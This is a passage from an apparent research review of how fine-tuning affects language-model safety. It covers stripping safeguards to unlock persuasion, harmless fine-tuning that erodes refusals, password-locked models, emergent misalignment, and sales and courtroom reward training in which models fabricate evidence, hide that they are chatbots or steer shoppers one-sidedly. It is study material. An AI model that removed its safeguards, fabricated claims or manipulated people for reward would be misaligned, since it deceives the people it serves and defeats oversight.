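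Persuasion might follow the same pattern less steeply. On the earlier trend line for open models, a hundredfold increase in computing power would make a conversation about a third more persuasive. If that line holds once safeguards are gone, a larger model would be somewhat more dangerous than a smaller one, but whether it complied with requests to persuade would matter much more. Researchers could test this by removing the safeguards from models of several sizes and measuring how well they persuade people of harmless claims. They could then combine the results with counts of how often the models try to persuade on extreme topics, much as Dombrowski and colleagues combine knowledge and compliance.

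### Uncovered, taught or damaged

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards mostly exposed persuasive ability it already had. The original model already produced arguments for every kind of extreme act, and on conspiracy theories the altered copy changed beliefs by about as much as the standard model. The unchanged biology scores in the Llama family suggest that knowledge also predates the fine-tuning, since a model can't learn hundreds of biology facts from a small set of examples that mainly teach it to comply.

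*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) makes this reading more plausible. Greenblatt and Roger trained models to show certain abilities only when a prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore an ability fully. It could also restore hidden abilities that the demonstrations did not cover, including some locked behind a different password. If safety training restrains persuasion in a similar way, training a model to comply with one kind of harmful request could release its persuasive ability on others. However, safety training isn't designed to hide an ability behind a password. Greenblatt and Roger also caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when a model is better at a task than the people demonstrating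 it.

The Llama result is harder to classify. The second fine-tune used persuasive arguments, so it may have taught the model something new. It may also have shown the model which of its existing ways of writing to use. Using a reward model to select among a small model's own replies made that model more persuasive without changing its weights. In Donoway and colleagues' simple theoretical models, learning the expected form of an answer produces a quick early improvement that is distinct from acquiring an ability, so some of the Llama model's gain could have come from learning what a short written argument should look like. Measuring its persuasiveness at several points during training would help, although an early jump could mean either that training uncovered an existing ability or that the model learned a format.

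Removing safeguards can also damage a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed them by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions usually fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a removal method that needs no training caused almost none. Together with the GPT-4o results, this suggests that a skilled person can largely avoid the damage, especially with a large model.

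Damage to a model doesn't always make it less persuasive. When arguing against conspiracy theories, the altered GPT-4o made more false claims than the standard model (11.8 percent compared with 4.5 percent), yet it shifted people's beliefs by about as much. This loss of accuracy harms anyone who wants reliable advice, but it may not hinder a propagandist, because listeners seldom notice the errors.

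## Can harmless fine-tuning loosen the restraint?

Harmless fine-tuning sometimes loosens the restraint. It has made some models far more likely to comply with harmful requests, left others about the same and made a few safer. Most of the evidence comes from counting how often models answer harmful requests. In one experiment that counted unprompted persuasion instead, training a small model on arguments about harmless subjects made it argue for conspiracy theories much more often.

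### The first demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, two leading models of the time, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, none of which was meant to teach harm. One collection, used only for Llama 2, was about pictures.

They tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

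| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2, LLaVA-Instruct (pictures) | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 18 fully harmful replies to about 105. In both models, and with every dataset, restraint weakened more on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects. Fraud and campaigning both involve persuasion, but these were requests for help with it. A model can treat requests for help very differently from requests to argue for something, as GPT-4o did when it refused to help with acts that it would argue for.

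Accidental loss of the restraint is also hard to screen for. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that a filter that looks for harmful training examples will find nothing in a harmless dataset.

### What newer models do

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced conflicting results about how large the problem is. Most used small open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026.

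The most alarming figures come from Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on everyday instructions, comparing LoRA with ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. They tested the models on Qi and colleagues' benchmark, but with a different judge.

| Unsafe replies | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.2% | 7.3% |
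| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 63.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 4.5% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 57.9% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 9.1% |

Fine-tuning on 100 examples did no measurable harm with LoRA but a great deal when it changed all the weights. Some of that harm was general damage to the models' abilities. Llama's accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. Since guessing would score 25 percent, Llama lost almost a third of its score above chance. Qwen lost less than a tenth and still became unsafe, so general damage can't be the main explanation for both models.

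Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, got much milder results. They used LoRA to train four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, and kept the version of each model that did best at its task, as a company probably would. They then asked each of these versions 1,840 harmful questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 5.1 percent of the questions before training and to between 3.6 and 7.8 percent afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 27.0 percent to between 5 and 14 percent after training on three of the four tasks.

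After training on the remaining task, Qwen3 4B appeared to get much worse, with its rate of unsafe replies rising to 48.7 percent. The task was to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and the model began to answer dangerous questions that way too. The automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Results also depended on the choice of test. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

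The effect of harmless fine-tuning also varies with the language of the training data. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and evaluated 357 versions of six small models. Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2 percent of harmful English requests before training, 65.5 percent after training in English, and 76.8 percent after training in Hindi. A gentler version of the English training raised the rate only to 44.1 percent. The larger Gemma 3 4B hardly changed after training in English. After training in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, although training in other languages generally made it comply with fewer in English. A developer who tested that model only in English would have missed the increase in Portuguese.

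Fine-tuning can also lower compliance with harmful requests by making a model worse at answering anything. This probably happened to Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model, which complied with 83.2 percent of harmful English requests before training in Hindi and 36.5 percent after. Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made it less likely to comply with harmless requests.

Developers' own later training can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested successive stages of OLMo 3, an open model whose makers release checkpoints from throughout its training. The ordinary chat version gave unsafe answers to 4.8 percent of the requests in one benchmark after supervised fine-tuning, and to 9.8 percent after two further stages of post-training. The version trained to reason at length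 ended at 15.3 percent. Both were much safer than the base model, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4 percent. The two versions had different training data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't show that learning to reason caused the difference between them.

### How much of a change is luck?

Two people can fine-tune the same model on the same data with the same settings and get noticeably different safety scores. Parts of training are random, including the order of the training examples, and a number called the seed fixes these choices. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each training run with five seeds and tested 150 versions of two small models from Meta and Mistral. In the most extreme case, the model trained with one seed complied with 73 percent of 440 harmful requests and the model trained with another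 complied with 82 percent, a difference of about 40 requests.

If results across seeds follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of five runs will be about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average. A 9-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a single run could land 8 points above or below the average. The 9-point gap was the worst case, so the usual variation is smaller. Results also varied without new training, because models normally choose their words partly at random. One fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for requesting abuse of Asian students on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another.

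The direction of the change was much more reliable than its size. Both models became clearly less safe after fine-tuning on either harmless dataset, whichever seed the researchers used. A single run can therefore be good evidence of a change of 40 or 70 points, but it is poor evidence of a 5-point change or of a slight difference in safety between two fine-tuned models.

Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and on average it became safer. According to OpenAI's log, the company checked the new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer. OpenAI may also have added safeguards that outsiders cannot see, during training or use, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini itself is resistant. The fine-tuned copies complied with harmful requests less often, but when they did write hateful or threatening text, some of it was more abusive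 than anything the original produced.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A restrained model should refuse harmful requests, and it should also not press a harmful view on someone who never asked for it. *Emergent Persuasion* tested the second requirement with a version of the Attempt to Persuade Eval that removed the instruction to persuade. The simulated user still opened by doubting a claim, and the researchers counted how often the model's first reply argued for the claim.

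The model, Qwen2.5 7B, often argued unprompted even before any changes. It argued for 91 percent of the harmless facts that a user doubted, which is usually desirable, but also for 23 percent of the conspiracy theories. It argued for none of the extreme acts.

The researchers first steered Qwen's internal activity towards malice, flattery and making things up. The replies took on the intended character, but attempts to persuade hardly changed, and they became slightly rarer on several kinds of topic. The largest increase the researchers single out was 4 points, on conspiracy theories. Even a steering pattern built from examples of persuasion in the original benchmark made little difference, so the weak result wasn't simply due to choosing unrelated traits.

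Fine-tuning had much larger effects. The researchers trained one copy of the model on about 1,000 written arguments for 56 claims on subjects that were neither harmful nor polarising. They had removed every argument written to deceive, though the rest weren't necessarily accurate. They trained another copy on replies in the voice of a malicious character.

| Unprompted attempts to persuade | Original | Trained on harmless arguments | Trained on malicious persona |
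|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Extreme acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The malicious persona also cut the model's attempts to persuade doubters of harmless facts from 91 to 6 percent. Training on harmless arguments raised attempts on harmless opinions from 59 to 72 percent and left attempts on controversial subjects almost unchanged, at 77 percent compared with 78.

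The benchmark has about 100 claims of each kind, which is enough to check which of these changes are larger than chance. For two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n claims, a rough 95 percent interval for the difference is:

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The 36-point increase for conspiracy theories has an interval of about 23 to 49. The 8-point increase for undermining human control has an interval of −5 to 21, so there may have been no real change. The 4-point increase for extreme acts is weaker still. If both models were equally likely to argue for such acts, a split of four claims to none would occur about one time in eight.

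These intervals account only for variation in which claims were tested and how the model happened to reply. The researchers trained each copy with a single seed, so the intervals leave out the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues measured. The conspiracy result and the malicious-persona results are large enough to hold up despite that variation, but the other two increases on harmful topics may not be.

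One of the published replies shows that harmful persuasion occurred at least once. A simulated user objected to kidnapping and torturing someone's relative, and the copy trained on harmless arguments disagreed, saying that such measures might sometimes be necessary to protect others. The original model had agreed with the user. However, no person checked the automatic judge's labels in this version of the test, and with only four attempts, one or two errors would matter.

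No human listener took part, so these figures don't tell us whether the training made Qwen any better at changing minds.

### Lost restraint or a habit of taking sides?

Training on the arguments may have weakened Qwen's restraint, or it may have led the model to take a position where it used to describe both sides. The sample replies suggest the second explanation. When a user said that fresh juice tastes no better than bottled, the original model praised the user's view as thoughtful and listed points in favour of each drink, while the fine-tuned copy argued for fresh juice.

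The pattern across topics supports the same conclusion. If the restraint had largely gone, attempts on extreme acts should have risen sharply, as they did with the malicious persona. They rose by at most 4 points, while attempts on conspiracy theories rose by 36 and attempts on harmless opinions by 13. The training data would teach a habit of arguing for whatever claim the user states, because the reply did this in every example.

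The model may even have learned to contradict people. The simulated user always starts out doubting the claim, so a model that disagrees with whatever the user says would score as one that promotes conspiracy theories. The scoring also ignores arguments against a claim, so a model that argued firmly for half the controversial claims and against the other half would appear to attempt persuasion only half the time. This could explain why the rate on controversial subjects stayed flat even though the sample replies became more one-sided.

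Varying the user's beliefs would help separate these explanations. If the fine-tuned copy also argued against conspiracy theories when the user believed them, it would have learned to disagree with the user. If it argued for them whatever the user believed, it would have learned to defend the claim under discussion. Sending it ordinary harmful requests would show whether its refusals had weakened as well.

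The distinction matters a great deal to a developer, though hardly at all to someone who doubts a conspiracy theory and then hears a case for it. Training on more examples of refusals would do little to correct a habit of taking sides, because the model isn't receiving a request that it could refuse. Companies that train models on persuasion outcomes, such as completed sales, might create this habit without noticing it in a test of refusals.

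### Forgetting

One explanation for accidental loss is that a model forgets its safety training as it learns something else. Fraser and colleagues tested this by having a Llama model answer the questions in the two harmless datasets and then training it on its own answers. It lost far less safety than when trained on the original answers. Fine-tuning therefore causes much loss only when the training contains something new to the model.

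The training data probably didn't teach the model new knowledge, since the questions were general ones of a kind it already handled. The style and format of the answers may have been less familiar. A model also predicts its own answers well, so training on them changes its weights less. We can't tell from the experiment whether safety suffers from unfamiliar content in particular or from any sufficiently large change to the weights.

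A model seems to keep its ability to recognise harm after harmless fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after such fine-tuning. Harmful and harmless requests remained clearly distinguishable, but the fine-tuned models' activity had shifted towards the pattern associated with complying.

Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by looking at which words a Llama model was preparing to say at each layer. They calculated a margin:

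margin = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

A positive margin means that the model is about to refuse. In the original model, refusal words became stronger than compliance words in the last layers. After harmless fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but compliance words gained strength earlier and were stronger at the end.

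They then copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original margin. This is less informative than it sounds, because the next word depends almost entirely on the final layer's activity, so copying it would transfer nearly any behaviour. They also found that starting the reply with an apology cut unsafe replies from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in one fine-tuned model, which they take as a sign that its safety knowledge was intact. But the same method works on base models that never had safety training, so the drop may not reflect safety knowledge at all.

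Their best evidence is that, after training on 100 harmless examples had led the model to give unsafe replies, ten examples of safe behaviour were enough to bring those replies back to zero. This suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse, although the experiment lacked a comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse.

### Overlap with harmful data

Another explanation is that some harmless examples change a model's weights in much the same way as harmful ones would. If so, removing those examples should protect the model. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to find the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with Llama 3.1 8B's safety training, then trained the model on each set. Unsafe replies rose to 52.7 percent with one method and 66.7 percent with the other, compared with 76.2 percent for randomly chosen examples.

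Overlap therefore seems to make the loss worse, but a model can lose most of its restraint without overlap. Choosing examples this way also didn't always help. In a version of Llama with additional safety training, the supposedly safer examples from one method did more harm than random ones, at 70.6 percent compared with 63.4.

### A shift in persona

Fine-tuning may also change the character that a model presents, and with it behaviour that the training examples didn't cover. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Fraser and colleagues describe how Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly in response to many unrelated questions. This may be because the easiest way for a model to fit such examples is to become the kind of character who would write them. Later work, which *Emergent Persuasion* builds on, identified features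 of a model's internal activity that correspond to such personas and appear to control the effect.

The copy of Qwen with the malicious persona fits this account. It argued for extreme acts and stopped defending plain facts, which looks more like a consistent character than a list of learned topics. But it was trained on openly malicious replies, so a broad change is less surprising than it was after training on code. Neither case involved harmless fine-tuning.

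The case for a persona shift is weaker for harmless data. Steering Qwen towards malice, flattery or making things up did not make it persuade more, although changing its weights may alter its character more deeply than steering can. Ordinary instruction data might still teach a milder character that always answers. The shift towards compliance in *DataShield* is consistent with this, but it could also be a simple habit. Training a companion model to be warm is a more direct test, because the developer changes the character on purpose.

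None of these explanations predicts which models will be affected. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the internal boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In five of their six models, training in English moved the boundary furthest but often changed compliance least. In the Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest increases in compliance, while in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small movements came with more refusals. Until researchers can explain that difference, developers can learn how harmless training has affected a model only by retesting it in every language its users speak.

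## What does training a model to sell do to its methods?

Training a model only to persuade people or make sales can make it much more likely to deceive. In a simulated courtroom, small models trained to convince a juror went from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. In a simulated shop, the increase was tiny. A sales assistant tested on 100 real websites made few unsupported claims, but its developer had also trained it to follow rules.

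### Why developers train on results

A company can teach a model to sell by having it imitate pitches that people have written, but the model then learns what the writers think works. Sales records show what actually worked, and a busy shop collects them in far greater numbers than any team of writers could produce pitches.

Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text. They collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which wording drew more clicks. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For an advertisement x and a new text y, AdLlama's training maximised the average of:

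r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − α · length(y)

Here r is the reward model's score, the middle term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, and α is the penalty for each extra token. The researchers chose clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. In an experiment with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised the share of viewers who clicked to about 3.3 percent, from about 3.1 percent with a model trained by imitation.

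The reward formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a false text that draws more clicks than a true one earns more reward. Advertisers must select each text before it runs, which gives them a chance to catch false claims.

A reward for results can also undo safety training without anyone intending it. In the earlier example of a hesitating customer, safety training cut the odds of an invented deadline to 1 to 80. Suppose that the deadline closes more sales, so that a sales reward favours it by 6β. The new odds are:

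(1/80) × exp(6) ≈ 5

The model would then invent a deadline in about five replies out of six.

A model's most effective sales tactic may be not mentioning that it is a chatbot. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites an experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7 percent. A model rewarded only for renewals, and free to choose whether to tell customers, would learn not to.

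### A courtroom with a fixed list of evidence

It is hard to tell whether a model has invented a claim when it can bring in any fact. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, avoided this problem by using 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, so any witness or document the model mentions that isn't on the list is invented.

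The model in training plays the prosecutor and sees all the evidence. A larger Qwen model plays the juror and states a probability of guilt after each of three exchanges. The reward is:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

Here μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third exchange, and f is a score for formatting the reply correctly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have about 4 and 8 billion weights, on 1,121 of the cases and tested them on the other 100. They never told the models to lie, and they asked the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented.

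Training made both models far more persuasive. A stubborn juror initially put the probability of guilt at 0.1, so the largest possible rise was 0.9. Qwen3-4B raised the juror's estimate by 0.49 before training and 0.86 afterwards, while Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37 before and 0.86 afterwards.

With training, fabrications rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained Qwen3-4B fabricated something in nearly every case with a stubborn juror, and in 73 percent of cases with a neutral juror who started at 0.5. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag, it cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the case dates from before 1914, when surveillance video did not exist.

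The juror accepted such claims partly because it had been told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An invented note therefore worked as well as a real one. This makes the experiment poor evidence of how well the same lies would work on people, though it is still good evidence of what a model learns when lying isn't penalized.

Wei and colleagues looked for 42 tactics and classed 11 of them as illegitimate. The number of different illegitimate tactics per case rose by more than 25 percent. Besides fabrication, the trained models more often distorted real evidence and told the juror what to believe, for instance that the probability of guilt was now above 90 percent. A language model that has to state a number may be more open to that kind of pressure than a person. The 31 tactics classed as legitimate include time pressure and appeals to guilt and fear, which can also be manipulative,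 so the count may miss some manipulation.

After their courtroom training, both Qwen models also fabricated substantially more in two tasks they had not been trained on, and Qwen3-8B's fabrications more than doubled. In one task, taken from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, and knows the truth about features such as its size and whether it has a garage. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient.

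Training on persuasion made fabrication much more frequent, but it probably didn't teach the models to fabricate, since they already did so about once per case before training. Abdulhai and colleagues likewise found that eight existing models deceived the listener in about 26 percent of their turns when given ordinary goals.

### Honest tactics also worked

To find out which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations in which the models had followed various instructions. Some cases are easier to win than others, so they adjusted for the case, the model and the instructions before calculating a correlation for each tactic k:

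r_k = Corr(x̃_k, ỹ)

Here y is the juror's final belief, x_k is 1 if the prosecutor used tactic k and 0 if not, and the tildes mark the adjusted values. Distorting evidence, fabricating evidence and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations with belief. Logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point early) also correlated with higher belief.

These correlations don't prove that any tactic persuaded the juror, because a model may use different tactics when a conversation is going well. But they suggest that a prosecutor could win honestly. The reward didn't favor honest arguments, so training could settle on whichever successful tactics were easiest to find.

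### Fabrications that the model accepts as true

To tell whether false claims were lies or mistakes, Wei and colleagues collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of its training. They asked copies of the model saved at the same three points whether each claim was true. Sometimes they asked a plain question with the evidence attached. At other times they put the model back into the conversation as prosecutor and had a judge demand a truthful answer.

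The models accepted some fabrications as true even when asked plainly, and accepted more in the role of prosecutor. Copies from later in training were worse at recognising the same set of fabrications. Yet the claims fabricated late in training were easier to recognise than the early ones, so training had apparently made the fabrications more blatant.

Some of the fabrications were therefore probably mistakes. A wrong answer doesn't prove the model was mistaken, since a model trained to argue for conviction may favour the prosecution when answering any question about a case. Either way, a developer could not rely on asking the model whether its own sales claims were true.

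### Which remedies lasted

Wei and colleagues first tried written guidance that listed the legitimate and illegitimate tactics and banned the illegitimate ones. Before any persuasion training, this reduced the number of illegitimate tactics by 6.2 percent in Qwen3-4B and 13.8 percent in Qwen3-8B. The reductions were larger when the models were also fine-tuned on clean examples. They were 45.1 percent in the 4B model and 16.4 percent in the 8B model when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the examples, and 19.2 and 27.2 percent when each model wrote its own.

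Most of this improvement faded once the models were trained to change beliefs, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest. Some models listed the banned tactics in their reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

The remedy that lasted was to change the reward:

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · (number of different illegitimate tactics used)

A single illegitimate tactic now increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The table compares the results with those of training on belief change alone. The gains for belief change alone come from the belief shifts reported earlier. Those models had no written guidance, so the comparison is approximate.

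| Training | Illegitimate tactics, 4B and 8B | Gain in persuasive effect, 4B and 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief change alone | up by more than 25% in both | 76% and 132% |
| With the penalty | down 56.7% and 55.3% | 27.3% and 26.0% |
| With the penalty, after GPT-5.4-mini's examples | down 72.1% and 60.5% | 31.0% and 48.5% |

The penalised models still became more persuasive, but they missed much of the possible gain. A company that keeps its model honest may therefore sell less than a competitor that doesn't.

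The penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe, more than it reduced distortions and fabrications. This may be partly because the penalty counts each tactic only once per case, so fabrications after the first don't increase it. Penalizing every fabricated claim would be easy to test.

The penalty also depends on the judge detecting the tactics, and the same Qwen model acted as both judge and juror. A model in training could learn tactics that this judge doesn't detect. Human reviewers agreed with 95 percent of the judge's verdicts in 30 conversations, about half of them from penalised models, but the reviewers could already see the verdicts, which tends to raise agreement.

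Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them nearly perfect at it, but they used about as many illegitimate tactics as before. The penalised models used fewer such tactics without becoming much better at detecting fabrications. Changing the reward also worked for Abdulhai and colleagues. The model they rewarded for not misleading the listener deceived 77.6 percent less than other instruction-trained models.

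### A much smaller effect in a simulated shop

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a task closer to ordinary selling. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote one-paragraph pitches for electronic goods from Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o-mini each read two pitches for the same product and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the customers' comments.

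The table shows how often the trained model's pitch beat the original model's (50 percent would be a tie) and how many pitches another model labeled unfair or deceptive.

| Model and training | Won against the original | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
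| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

In one case, a watch cover became "soft and flexible silicone", although the description never mentioned the material.

El and Zou summarise their sales results as a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 percent more deceptive. Its gain measures performance in contests between two sales pitches, not goods sold.

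The absolute changes are also very small. Each test covered 1,024 products, so the 14.0 percent rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches. A rough 95 percent interval for that change runs from a decrease of 1.0 percentage point to an increase of 1.7. The direction was more consistent, since deception also rose in all four versions that the researchers trained on a different set of simulated customers. But Qwen's largest relative rise, 57 percent, came with almost no gain in sales appeal, so the customers don't seem to have been rewarding deception.

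The courtroom models probably changed so much more because they had three rounds to persuade a stubborn listener, and because that listener believed whatever evidence they presented. Lying helps less in a pitch for a phone case.

El and Zou checked one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the text-feedback version of Llama in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which closely matches the simulated customers' choices. Each person made about 24 choices, but El and Zou treated them all as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. The match also doesn't show that people liked the deceptive pitches, since nearly all the pitches were honest.

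When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the company rejected their election data as unsafe but let them train the model to sell.

### What real shoppers notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) studied what shoppers choose by having 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a title from a catalogue of 5,495. One in five of the books they saw was randomly designated "sponsored". The five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received instructions to promote these books but no fine-tuning, so the experiment measures how standard models behave when a shop asks them to sell, not the effect of sales training.

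The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. It is zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
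| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose one. The labels didn't significantly reduce the effect. Results were similar for all five models, so a shop can steer its customers this way without removing any safety training.

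The chatbots rarely relied on outright lies. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The models mostly praised the sponsored books at length and gave the rest caveats or flat, brief descriptions. Both ways of playing down the alternatives were more strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was, although the researchers did not assign these tactics at random.

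Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it, between 30 and 39 percent, did not differ significantly between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots created real conviction, which may be too strong, since most people in every group preferred the dollar. The result does suggest that shoppers didn't feel cheated, and that a sales model trained on purchases would get little feedback discouraging its methods.

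### From simulated buyers to real sales

Simulated buyers can judge thousands of pitches overnight, but they aren't very stable. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, when playing a customer, slipped into the seller's role 17.44 percent of the time. A model trained specifically to play customers did so 8.8 percent of the time. Tannenbaum notes that sales models' scores with these two simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24, so a model that sells well to one may do poorly with the other.

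Real buyers can also find out that they were misled. Someone who receives a plastic watch cover sold as silicone can return it and complain, which gives a company a reason to penalize false claims. But a customer is unlikely to return a book because the chatbot was unenthusiastic about a different one. Training on real sales may therefore discourage lies that customers discover while encouraging one-sided advice that they don't notice. It can discourage those lies only if the reward accounts for later returns and complaints.

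Companies already use such systems on a large scale. *One Model, Multiple Goals* (2026) describes an e-commerce system that phoned customers in a campaign reaching 3.1 million people. Compared with a scripted system, the new system raised purchases and other conversions by 21.5 percent in one group and 32.6 percent in another.

Tannenbaum's description of Javo, a product of the company he founded and runs, is the most detailed public account of how a working sales model learns. He fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to imitate the sellers in 4.6 million commercial conversations. Further training favoured replies followed by a booking, a sales lead or a stated wish to buy over replies followed by the customer stalling or leaving. All three signs of success appear before a customer could return anything. A separate set of examples taught the model not to invent discounts or make claims absent from the catalogue.

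Versions trained without some of these parts show what each contributes. The sales score, out of 10, comes from simulated customers. The other column shows how many retail tasks the model completed correctly under a shop's policies.

| Version | Sales score | Retail tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-32B | 5.73 | 65% |
| Imitation of sellers only | 6.51 | 70% |
| Imitation and outcomes, no rule examples | 7.13 | 58% |
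| Full training, with rule examples | 7.01 | 73% |

Training on outcomes without rule examples raised the sales score but left the model worse at following policy than the original. Adding the examples made it better at following policy than the original and lowered the sales score by only 0.12 points, a difference that could be chance. This agrees with the courtroom result that honest methods have to be part of the training objective, though including them reduced performance much less here. But the retail test doesn't count fabrications, so the two experiments measure different failures.

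On 100 live websites with 14.8 million visitors, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent compared with having no assistant. Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 percent of its replies and in 0.56 percent of replies from an assistant running on GPT-5.2. Both assistants were instructed not to use pressure tactics, and a filter checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them, so the low rates reflect the whole system and not the model alone.

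Javo is strong evidence that a model can learn from sales without filling its replies with false claims. It is much weaker evidence about manipulation in general, because the auditors looked for false claims and tactics such as false urgency, but not for the lopsided descriptions that worked so well on book buyers. The live test also left out the version without rule examples, so it doesn't show how a reward for sales alone affects the way a model treats real customers.

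## What happens when a model is tuned to be a companion?

Fine-tuning a model to sound warm can make it less accurate, especially when the user is sad or mistaken. It may also weaken refusals, but the evidence for that is mixed. Several companion apps use guilt or curiosity to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, and outsiders can't tell whether that comes from fine-tuning or from the model's instructions.

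### What companion companies optimise

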